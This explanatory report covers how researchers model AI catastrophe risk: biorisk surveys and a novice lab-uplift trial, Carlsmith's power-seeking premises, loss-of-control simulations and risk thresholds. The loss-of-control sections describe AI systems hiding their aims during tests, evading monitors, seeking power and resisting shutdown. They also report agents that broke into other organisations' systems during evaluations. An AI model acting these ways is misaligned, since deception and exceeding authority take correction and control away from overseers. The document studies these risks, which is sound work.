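*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the total directly. They gave the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for each of thirteen AI capabilities, assuming that developers had reached that capability by early 2026.

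The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. These figures aren't directly comparable with Righetti's, because the survey covered attackers of every kind but set a death threshold ten times as high.

By the experts' estimates, two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

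Oddly, the median expert associated slightly more risk with AI passing a test than with half of non-experts actually being able to make a virus. The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of much broader ability, or the difference may be noise in a small sample. Either way, the estimates are too rough to rank one capability above another.

OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists by April 2025, although most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had expected this only after 2030. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

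Taken literally, the survey now implies a risk of 1.5% for 2028, because the condition has been met. But an expert who had expected this to take five more years could reasonably conclude either that AI is more dangerous than expected, or that the test is easier than it looked or less closely related to what people can do in a laboratory. More on-screen test questions can't show which conclusion is right.

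### The laboratory trial

Direct evidence was scarce for a long time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and called it "nascent, often speculative in nature", or weak in method and transparency. A much better test came from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors, so the model, the survey and the trial are not fully independent.)

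The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

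In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the effect of AI could be anywhere from cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and their belief that AI was helping them fell over the weeks.

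Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They also overestimated how well novices would do without AI. On the virology test, by contrast, they had underestimated AI. A modeller who corrected only for that underestimate, by assuming that AI is more capable than forecasters think, would probably overestimate the risk.

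*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices with and without AI, but on problems solved at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the laboratory trial's, so the trial makes 4.16 an unlikely value for the effect of AI on laboratory success in Righetti's model.

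### How far a wide interval should move the model

As in the hacking trial, AI may have had an effect even though the difference wasn't significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A modeller should therefore combine the trial's result with an estimate made before the trial, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

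Suppose that, before the trial, a modeller accepted the forecasters' prediction that AI would multiply success by 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), and was 95% sure that this was right to within a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.56 for the prediction and 0.61 for the trial. Each gets a weight w of one over its standard deviation squared, which gives 3.2 and 2.7:

ln(new estimate) = (w₁ ln 2.25 + w₂ ln 0.79) / (w₁ + w₂) = 0.33

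The new estimate is therefore about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.1. The trial has moved the estimate more than halfway from 2.25 towards no effect, but the interval still includes a tripling. The estimate would have moved less if the modeller had been much surer of the prediction.

The next table puts various results into Righetti's model, changing only the science graduates' laboratory success.

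| Effect of AI on science graduates | Laboratory success | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.16% |
| Multiplied by 1.4 | 1.4% | 0.17% |
| Multiplied by 2.62, the top of the trial's interval | 2.6% | 0.21% |
| Raised by 7 percentage points | 8% | 0.38% |
| Raised by 10 percentage points, as Righetti assumes | 11% | 0.47% |

The fourth row uses the same trial as the third but expresses the effect in percentage points. The trial's 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, while Righetti's model gives science graduates a 1% chance of success, so a gain of 7 points is a much larger multiple in his model. The trial doesn't show whether AI adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate or multiplies it, and the choice between these assumptions changes the result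 by a factor of nearly two.

On either scale, the trial is evidence that mid-2025 AI had not reached Righetti's assumed 10-point rise. It is weaker evidence about his exact scenario, which allows three months instead of eight weeks and requires making an influenza virus from start to finish. The researchers had simplified some tasks, supplied the laboratory and separated steps that a real attacker would have to combine. They also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most capable AI. For a 2026 AI model, the modeller has to guess how much AI has progressed since mid-2025 and widen the interval again.

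The trial also left out trained biologists, who account for most of the baseline risk. If AI doubled their success rate but no one else's, the annual probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%, which is higher than in the first three rows of the table. A trial with trained biologists would therefore be at least as useful for the model as another trial with novices.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters lowered their estimates for 2028 slightly after seeing the trial's results. They also said that if a future trial found that AI multiplied success by five, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. In Righetti's model, multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone except the biologists also roughly doubles the annual probability, from 0.16% to 0.33%. The forecasters'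 views are therefore consistent with the model's structure, though both could be wrong.

### Whether rare terrorism can be modelled

Critics can object that this kind of model makes guesses about terrorists look like measurements. We can't correct the guesses from the historical record, because it is compatible with Righetti's whole range. Fifty years without a lone-wolf epidemic would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 0.02%, 93% likely if it were 0.15%, and still 49% likely if it were 1.4%.

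The objection is most serious for intent. Terrorism comes in waves, and one widely reported attack can inspire others. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. Public records also omit plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over thirty times the public rate.

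Terrorists also choose between methods. Someone who finds one method blocked may switch to another, and someone who learns that a method has become easy may want to use it for the first time. Intent therefore depends on the other factors, and a fixed rate leaves out that dependence. Righetti allows for this by doubling intent in his AI scenario, but the doubling is a guess. He also acknowledges that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

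He replies that people will make decisions about AI and bioterrorism anyway, and that a simple model at least shows which assumptions those decisions depend on. He presents the model as a complement to qualitative analysis and recommends consulting experts with a range of views. The literature he cites suggests a "semi-quantitative" approach for the same reasons.

Models can also reveal mistaken estimates that would stay hidden if experts gave only a total. The highest survey answers put intent among science graduates at 100 per million a year. Righetti's other figures imply that about 52,000 of them could carry out an attack today, so this rate would mean about five successful releases a year. Nothing like that has happened, so either the rate or the number of capable people must be far too high.

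A second reply is that the effect of AI can be easier to estimate than the baseline. If intent were ten times lower in every group, the annual probability would fall to 0.016% without AI and 0.11% with it, but AI would still multiply the risk by seven. That ratio helps in comparing AI models or safeguards, but not in deciding how much to spend on safeguards, since the expected deaths would also be ten times lower.

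Even the sevenfold increase depends on a guess about who wants to do harm. If biologists were no more likely than science graduates to attempt an attack, the baseline would be only 0.05%, and AI would multiply it by 17. Laboratory trials can't measure intent. Righetti expects it to be harder to estimate than most of the other factors, but thinks government agencies with private records of foiled plots may be able to narrow the range.

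## Loss of control: modelling an event without precedent

*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside effective human control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. In the most extreme version, AI permanently takes power away from nearly all of humanity. Modellers of loss of control have much less evidence to work with than Righetti, who could base parts of his epidemic model on degree records and natural pandemics.

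The cyber and epidemic models start from a baseline of risk without AI, but for loss of control that baseline is zero by definition. There is also no past case of full loss of control to learn from. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that people could fully observe such an event only once they could no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down.

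Researchers disagree about how loss of control would happen. Some expect one system to become much more capable very quickly, others expect many smaller failures to add up over years, and others doubt that capable systems would seek power at all. Modellers of cyber attacks can take the steps of an attack from the MITRE catalogue, but Jackson and colleagues note that there is no equivalent catalogue for loss of control. A modeller has to choose a scenario before estimating anything, and that choice may matter more than the estimates.

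Finally, an AI system may behave differently in tests than in use. Suppose that a safe system passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a system that hides its aims passes it 95% of the time. Someone who thought it 10% likely that a system was hiding its aims should still think it 9.6% likely after the system passes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate this risk step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at powerful skills such as scientific research or hacking. He worries that such systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up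 but doesn't try to spread, these systems would resist attempts to stop them.

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
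| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith explains most of the figures. He doubts the second premise a little because collections of specialised systems might do the work without making plans or understanding power. For the third, which he puts at 40%, he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, but thinks companies may deploy them anyway if they are profitable and rivals are doing the same. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning. For the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six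 Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humans losing control.

He calls the total of about 5% "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of his beliefs had changed. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% would have doubled the total, but so would several other combinations of changes.

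### Reviewers who disagreed a millionfold

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probability estimates. The first twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of almost four million. The median was just under 3% and the arithmetic mean about 17%, so the combined estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares their median answers from May 2023 with those of Carlsmith and two of the reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

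| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
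| **Product of the six** | **5%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **5%** | **65%** | **0.00002%** | **1%** |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about when the technology will arrive. Nearly all of the gap between their estimates comes from the third and fifth premises, where their answers differ by factors of 750 and 190, so better forecasts of AI progress would do almost nothing to narrow it.

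The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the rest. Part of the disagreement is moral, because the last premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, depends on what makes a future good. A record of predicting elections doesn't show that someone can judge that. Replacing the superforecasters' median for this premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

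Their answers to other questions are hard to reconcile with these. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, but an 80% chance that Carlsmith's kind of system would be possible and affordable to build by then. The definitions differ, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith questions whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

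Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their track record as a guide to questions this distant. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had similarly stayed close to their own estimates. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, since he would have grown more confident if the superforecasters had given high numbers.

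### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers thought that the six-premise format itself pushed the estimate down. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy.

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose someone should be 95% sure of each of six premises but gives each only 80%. Multiplying the six probabilities should give 74%, but this person gets 26%. With twelve premises, they would get 7% instead of 54%.

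Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage is probably one where developers ignored warnings and governments failed to cooperate, and those failures also make the fifth premise more likely. A forecaster who pictures today's world with a large accident added will therefore underestimate that premise's probability. An expert who forgets that most attackers inside a network are skilled will make a similar error.

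A catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. A laboratory without strong incentives might still build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, or a less sophisticated system might seek power.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this figure is much too low. His own estimate uses only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

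Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for routes outside the six premises. In reply to the rest of the objection, he argues that using fewer premises can hide real obstacles, and that some events do require many things to go wrong. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was used to the six premises by then and had tried to make the versions agree.

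The superforecasters' survey included a direct question about this problem. Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. The fallacy may explain some of this gap, but multiplying medians can give a misleading total even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose there are two premises, and one forecaster gives them probabilities of 20% and 90%, a second gives 90% and 20%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. Their own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is only 4%. To find out how much of the gap is due to the fallacy, a modeller would have to compare each forecaster's product with the same person's direct estimate.

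### Dividing survival into steps

The same bias can also make catastrophe look too likely. Soares thinks the argument for survival should be the one with many necessary steps. For example, someone might say that humanity survives only if researchers learn to make AI safe, every leading developer uses their methods, nobody steals a dangerous system, governments cooperate, the safeguards keep working as AI improves, and people notice mistakes in time.

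A forecaster who gives each of these six steps 80% gets a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe. If the same forecaster had instead given 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would have been 26%. The probability given to each step is the same in both cases, but dividing survival into steps instead of catastrophe nearly triples the estimated risk.

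Carlsmith did restate his argument in positive terms, with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But that version keeps the same six premises, and humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of them is false. It therefore doesn't test Soares's objection that survival may need several things to go right.

A step belongs in the chain only if failing at it would prevent the outcome, however long or short that makes the list. Many items on the survival list fail this test. For example, governments might not need to cooperate if safe AI turned out to be cheap. Some of Carlsmith's premises may fail it too. A forecaster could write out both chains and compare the risks they imply. If one gives 26% and the other 74%, at least one contains a mistake that the forecaster can look for.

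### Trees and networks

Carlsmith's chain follows one route to catastrophe, but a fault tree can include several. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for catastrophes caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in every respect. They took its structure from earlier writing on the subject and offered it as a foundation for later estimates. The tree shows which combinations of events could lead to disaster and marks where people could intervene. They concentrated on AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, so the tree would not cover a catastrophe caused by many ordinary AI agents.

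The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, whose summary report appeared in 2022, mapped a wider debate by connecting the main hypotheses about advanced AI in a diagram. Its researchers also built software that could accept probabilities for these hypotheses. This kind of map is probably more useful for finding where two people begin to disagree than for calculating an overall probability.

An essay submitted to a prize competition on AI risk uses a Bayesian network instead, and introduces it with an example. If there is a 30% chance that building general AI is feasible, and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is feasible, the chance that it exists is 24%. The essay then adds a 60% chance of a strong incentive to build it, and assumes that the chance of someone building feasible AI is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it. The chance that general AI exists falls to 17%, which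 the essay presents as correcting an overestimate.

But the new figures imply, on average, only a 56% chance that someone builds feasible AI. A forecaster who believed the original 80% should have chosen figures that average 80%, which would have left the total unchanged. Adding a variable to a network may prompt a forecaster to reconsider the earlier number, but it isn't evidence that the number was wrong.

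A network is more helpful when incentives affect both whether people build a system and whether they deploy it. The essay's full model includes links of this kind and gives a 1.7% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070, or 5.3% if general AI exists by then. But every link requires more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination of causes, and for loss of control nobody has observed any of those combinations.

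### A simulation built on other people's numbers

A June 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, combines a bow-tie diagram with a Monte Carlo simulation. It estimates a 12.8% chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The left side of the bow-tie has six threats, including AI that improves itself, AI that deceives its developers, and people who misuse AI. Two or three barriers stand in the way of each threat. For deception, the central values are a 20% chance that the threat arises and chances of 60%, 50% and 45% that each barrier fails:

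0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

Adding the corresponding results for all six threats gives 12.4%, which needs only a calculator. The simulation mainly adds a range of results. Its 1,000 runs raise the total only to 12.8%, mostly because some input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

That range is far too narrow to describe what people know about the risk. The simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so high values usually offset low ones. Better methods of making AI safe appear as a barrier against three different threats, yet in a single run they can be strong against one and weak against another. The total is 4.3% if every input is at the bottom of its range and 30% if every input is at the top. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving only the six threats to their limits changes the total to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the published range.

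The inputs come from surveys, essays and reports, few of which state the number that the simulation uses. The appendix often notes that there is "no direct quote" and that the value is inferred. For instance, the 60% chance that AI escapes from a closed test environment rests partly on role-playing games in which one person, acting as the AI, tried to persuade another to let it out. The preprint reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak evidence that the result is right, because some of the same experts were sources for the inputs.

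The preprint's second result, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, is more misleading. The preprint concludes from it that safeguards would limit most of the harm, but its formula multiplies each consequence by the chance of losing control. With the central values, the formula gives about 1.8 with that chance included and about 14 without it, which is beyond the top of the scale. The severity looks low mainly because the simulation treats loss of control as unlikely.

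The preprint publishes all its inputs and formulas, so readers can find these problems. The bow-tie is also useful without the simulation, as a list of barriers that could fail for the same reason.

### What tests can measure

Experiments on current AI systems can provide better inputs for some of the early steps. Huang and colleagues divide loss of control into three factors: a motive that conflicts with what people intend, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They measure these with 29 tasks covering behaviour such as self-preservation, hacking and deception. They then multiply the three results into one score, so a system with harmful motives but very little ability gets a low score.

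They then tested whether the score predicts behaviour in longer simulations. They gave 13 AI models 400 contained test cases and counted a failure only when the model completed a harmful objective without a monitoring system detecting it. The models' scores correlated with their average failure rates at 0.84, but the correlation across individual scenarios was weaker, at 0.57.

With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to the Qwen family, so the sample provides less information than 13 unrelated models would. The two sets of tests also share a design, because the researchers built each simulation around one motive, one ability and one form of evasion from their list. Both the score and the simulations would therefore omit any route to losing control that is not on the list.

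Still, the results are more informative than capability tests alone. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but that Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, largely because of differences in evading monitoring. This helps developers compare models and choose safeguards, but it doesn't give the probability that either model will escape human control, because nobody knows how failures in a simulation translate into failures outside it. The monitor was also an older AI model, GPT-4.1, so a better one might have caught more failures.

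### Agents that exceeded their authority

Events outside simulations now provide some evidence too. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents suggest that agents sometimes exceed their authority and that the barriers around a test can fail. They provide much less evidence about later steps, such as whether an AI system could keep resisting people trying to stop it.

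Even for the early steps, calculating a rate takes the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than three in ten million, so developers would need to publish both numbers. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, so they may have been much more likely to break into systems than agents doing office work.

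The reason for the behaviour also matters. An agent that pursues its assigned task too aggressively can commit the same break-in as one that wants power for aims of its own. Both are dangerous, but they are different problems. Modellers will overestimate power-seeking if they count every incident as an example of it, and will miss early signs of it if they count none.

Incidents can also change two factors in opposite directions. They might lead Carlsmith to raise his probability for the third premise from 40% to 55%, because dangerous systems now look harder to avoid, and to lower his probability for the fifth from 40% to 29%, because alarmed governments and developers have begun to act. The total would stay at about 5%, even though he had learned a lot.

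Better evidence on early steps might not reduce disagreement about the total risk either. If everyone became certain of the first three premises, Carlsmith's remaining figures would imply a 25% risk and the superforecasters' would imply 0.5%. The ratio between the two estimates would rise from about 25 to about 50, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about what happens after AI starts to cause serious damage.

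### SaferAI's qualitative approach

SaferAI, which built the nine cyber models, has chosen a more qualitative approach to loss of control. In an online discussion of its method, a critic argued that models are much more informative for nuclear reactors than for cyber attacks or loss of control. SaferAI agreed about loss of control but was less sure the criticism applied to cyber attacks, for which it can still construct plausible paths to harm.

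Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, give related reasons for caution. They argue that without similar past events, it is very hard to know whether a set of scenarios is complete. When data is this poor, extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy, and a simpler model may be more reliable. This objection applies equally to Bayesian networks with dozens of variables and to the bow-tie simulation, but less to a short argument like Carlsmith's, which is not presented as precise.

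Engineers already have qualitative methods for systems whose parts interact in complicated ways. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts one that treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst identifies how people are supposed to control a particular AI system, finds the most similar standard arrangement, and works through a table of ways it can fail. In a hypothetical case, an operator has a working stop button but relies on the AI system's own activity reports. The analyst can recommend independent reports without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

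This approach can't show whether independent reports are worth $1 million or $1 billion, or whether a developer should buy them before a better stop button. The developer could still measure parts of the answer, such as how often operators notice a planted error in each kind of report and how long they take to press the button.

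## How a risk model is tested and used in decisions

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against decades of records, as insurers can with a flood model. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the catastrophes to happen would defeat the model's purpose. Modellers can still test many of the model's parts, and a decision-maker often doesn't need an exact figure for the total risk.

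### Predicting the steps

The model in the earlier ransomware example predicted that, with AI, 120 criminal groups would make six attempts each a year and succeed 21% of the time, giving 720 attacks and about 151 successes. Suppose investigators later count 1,000 attacks, of which 15% succeeded. The 150 successes make the model look almost perfect, although it predicted too few attacks and too high a success rate. Modellers should therefore publish a prediction for each step before the data arrives.

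A fairly small sample can show that an estimate is probably wrong. In the same model, attackers have a 60% chance of getting into a network. If investigators reconstruct 50 attacks and find that only 20 got in, the estimate is probably too high, because a result that low would happen only about three times in 1,000 if the true chance were 60%. The hard part is finding failed attacks, since few victims report them.

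Uplift studies can test other steps. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing a study's results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model, because modellers can't test a factor against a result they have already used to set it.

Even if every step passes its test, the model may leave out a route that attackers will use. Testing the steps also provides little evidence about the rare, enormous losses that can dominate the average loss.

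### Held-back data and second teams

In a *backtest*, modellers build the model from data up to, say, the end of 2023 and see how well it predicts 2024. They must not use the 2024 data until the model is finished. If they keep revising the model until it fits 2024, the fit no longer shows how well the model predicts new data. Expert estimates are also hard to backtest, because experts remember 2024 and can't give the estimates they would have given before it.

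Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, some of whom doubted that records of past attacks were good enough for backtests. Sources differ widely, especially about damage, so a good model could fail a backtest because the records are wrong. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, attacks made without it will also become harder to identify. Experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure a baseline without AI.

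Another test is to give the same scenario to two teams and let each choose its own steps, sources and experts. Similar results are reassuring as long as the teams didn't rely on the same few people and reports. If the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions cause the difference.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreeing on which safeguard works best may matter more than agreeing on the total risk. Suppose one team estimates annual damage of $50 million and the other $500 million, but both find that better backups would prevent 40% of it and email filters 10%. If the two safeguards cost the same, both teams prefer backups. But if backups cost $30 million a year, the teams still disagree about whether to buy them, because one expects them to save $20 million a year and the other $200 million.

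Weather forecasters average the forecasts of several models and give more weight to the models that have predicted best. People who model catastrophes can also average their models' results, but they have no record of successful predictions from which to set the weights.

### Sensitivity analysis

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the modeller varies the inputs within their plausible ranges to see how much the result changes. If doubling a factor hardly affects the result, an error in that factor matters little. The modeller can also replace one group of experts' estimates with another's and check whether the same factors still contribute most to the risk.

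Changing one factor at a time can be misleading, because errors in several factors multiply. A stable result also doesn't show that the model is right, since a model that leaves out an important route may be very stable.

### Updating on new evidence

The workshop participants wanted modellers to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. When a new kind of attack appears, modellers can then find the assumptions it undermines. Most participants thought that updating on a fixed schedule alone was not enough, and that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should also trigger an update. Anthropic said in its first Risk Report that it expected to publish a new report every three to six months, but it now releases models more often than that.

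The Beta distribution makes some updates very easy, because α and β work like counts of past successes and failures. Suppose experts estimate that attackers with a new AI model would get into 30% of small firms, with a 90% range from 10% to 55%. A Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7 fits this, so their opinion carries as much weight as ten observed attacks. Testers then use the AI model to attack a realistic practice network 20 times and succeed 12 times. The modeller adds the successes to α and the failures to β:

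α = 3 + 12 = 15

β = 7 + 8 = 15

new estimate = 15 / (15 + 15) = 50%

The 90% range is now 35% to 65%. If nothing else in the model changes, the estimated damage rises by two thirds.

This calculation gives a practice attack the same weight as a real one, but a practice network may have no staff to notice an intruder. A modeller who thinks each practice attack is a quarter as informative as a real one would add 3 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 40%. The quarter is a judgement that affects the answer as much as many of the experts' estimates do, so the modeller should publish it too.

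### Which measurement to pay for

A measurement is worth making only if it could change a decision. Its *value of information* is the average loss from deciding now minus the average loss from deciding after the measurement.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer could restrict an AI model's cyber features. This would cost $50 million in lost legitimate work and prevent all the damage that criminals would do with the model. The number of criminal groups that would use it is equally likely to be 10 or 50. Each group would probably do $2 million of damage, but there is a 10% chance that the figure is $20 million. The average damage is $3.8 million per group, or $114 million for the average of 30 groups. This is more than the $50 million cost, so a developer that has to decide now should restrict the features.

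| What the developer learns first | Best decision | Average cost | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restrict | $50 million | – |
| Damage per group | Restrict in either case | $50 million | $0 |
| Number of groups | Restrict only if there are 50 | $44 million | $6 million |
| Both | Restrict unless there are 10 groups doing $2 million each | $36.5 million | $13.5 million |

The damage per group is more uncertain than the number of groups, with a tenfold range instead of a fivefold one, but measuring it alone would not change the decision. Even at $2 million per group, the average total is $60 million, and the developer should still restrict the features. Once the developer knows that there are only 10 groups, the damage per group becomes worth measuring.

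These values are upper limits because real measurements leave some doubt and take time. A trial that ends after the developer has replaced the AI model may come too late to help. If the restriction cost only $10 million, no measurement would be worth paying for, since the lowest possible damage is $20 million.

### Risk thresholds in other industries

So far, the developer has weighed costs against damage. Many regulators also set a risk threshold, a limit that a company may not exceed even if doing so would be profitable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, GovAI, 2024) collects examples from several industries.

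In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so engineers have to calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times the allowed rate.

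The British nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that critics find vague. It usually means adding safeguards until the cost of another one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

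For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often use a *frequency–fatality curve*. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often an accident kills at least that many. The regulator draws a downward-sloping line as the limit. It might allow accidents that kill at least 10 people once in 10,000 years and accidents that kill at least 1,000 once in a million years. The risk model's curve must stay below the line everywhere. This avoids the problem that worried Kaplan and Garrick, because rare disasters are checked against their own limit instead of being averaged with frequent small accidents.

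Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

In Righetti's epidemic model, a hypothetical AI with no safeguards adds about 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. That is 8,500 times the British limit for 1,000 deaths, so the AI would exceed the limit even if the estimate were 100 times too high. A very uncertain estimate can therefore be good enough for a decision when it is far from the limit.

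The comparison is not entirely fair to AI, though, because the Swiss limit covers one tunnel or installation, while people all over the world may use a single AI model, which may also bring much larger benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used the aviation industry's revenue as a measure of benefit when working out how much benefit should justify a given risk. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

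Whoever sets the threshold also has to specify which risks it covers. American regulators used to allow each rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a regulator applies the same limit separately to every category, a company could pass by dividing one large risk into many small ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers tend to assess risks one by one in their safety policies, and often don't explain how to add them up.

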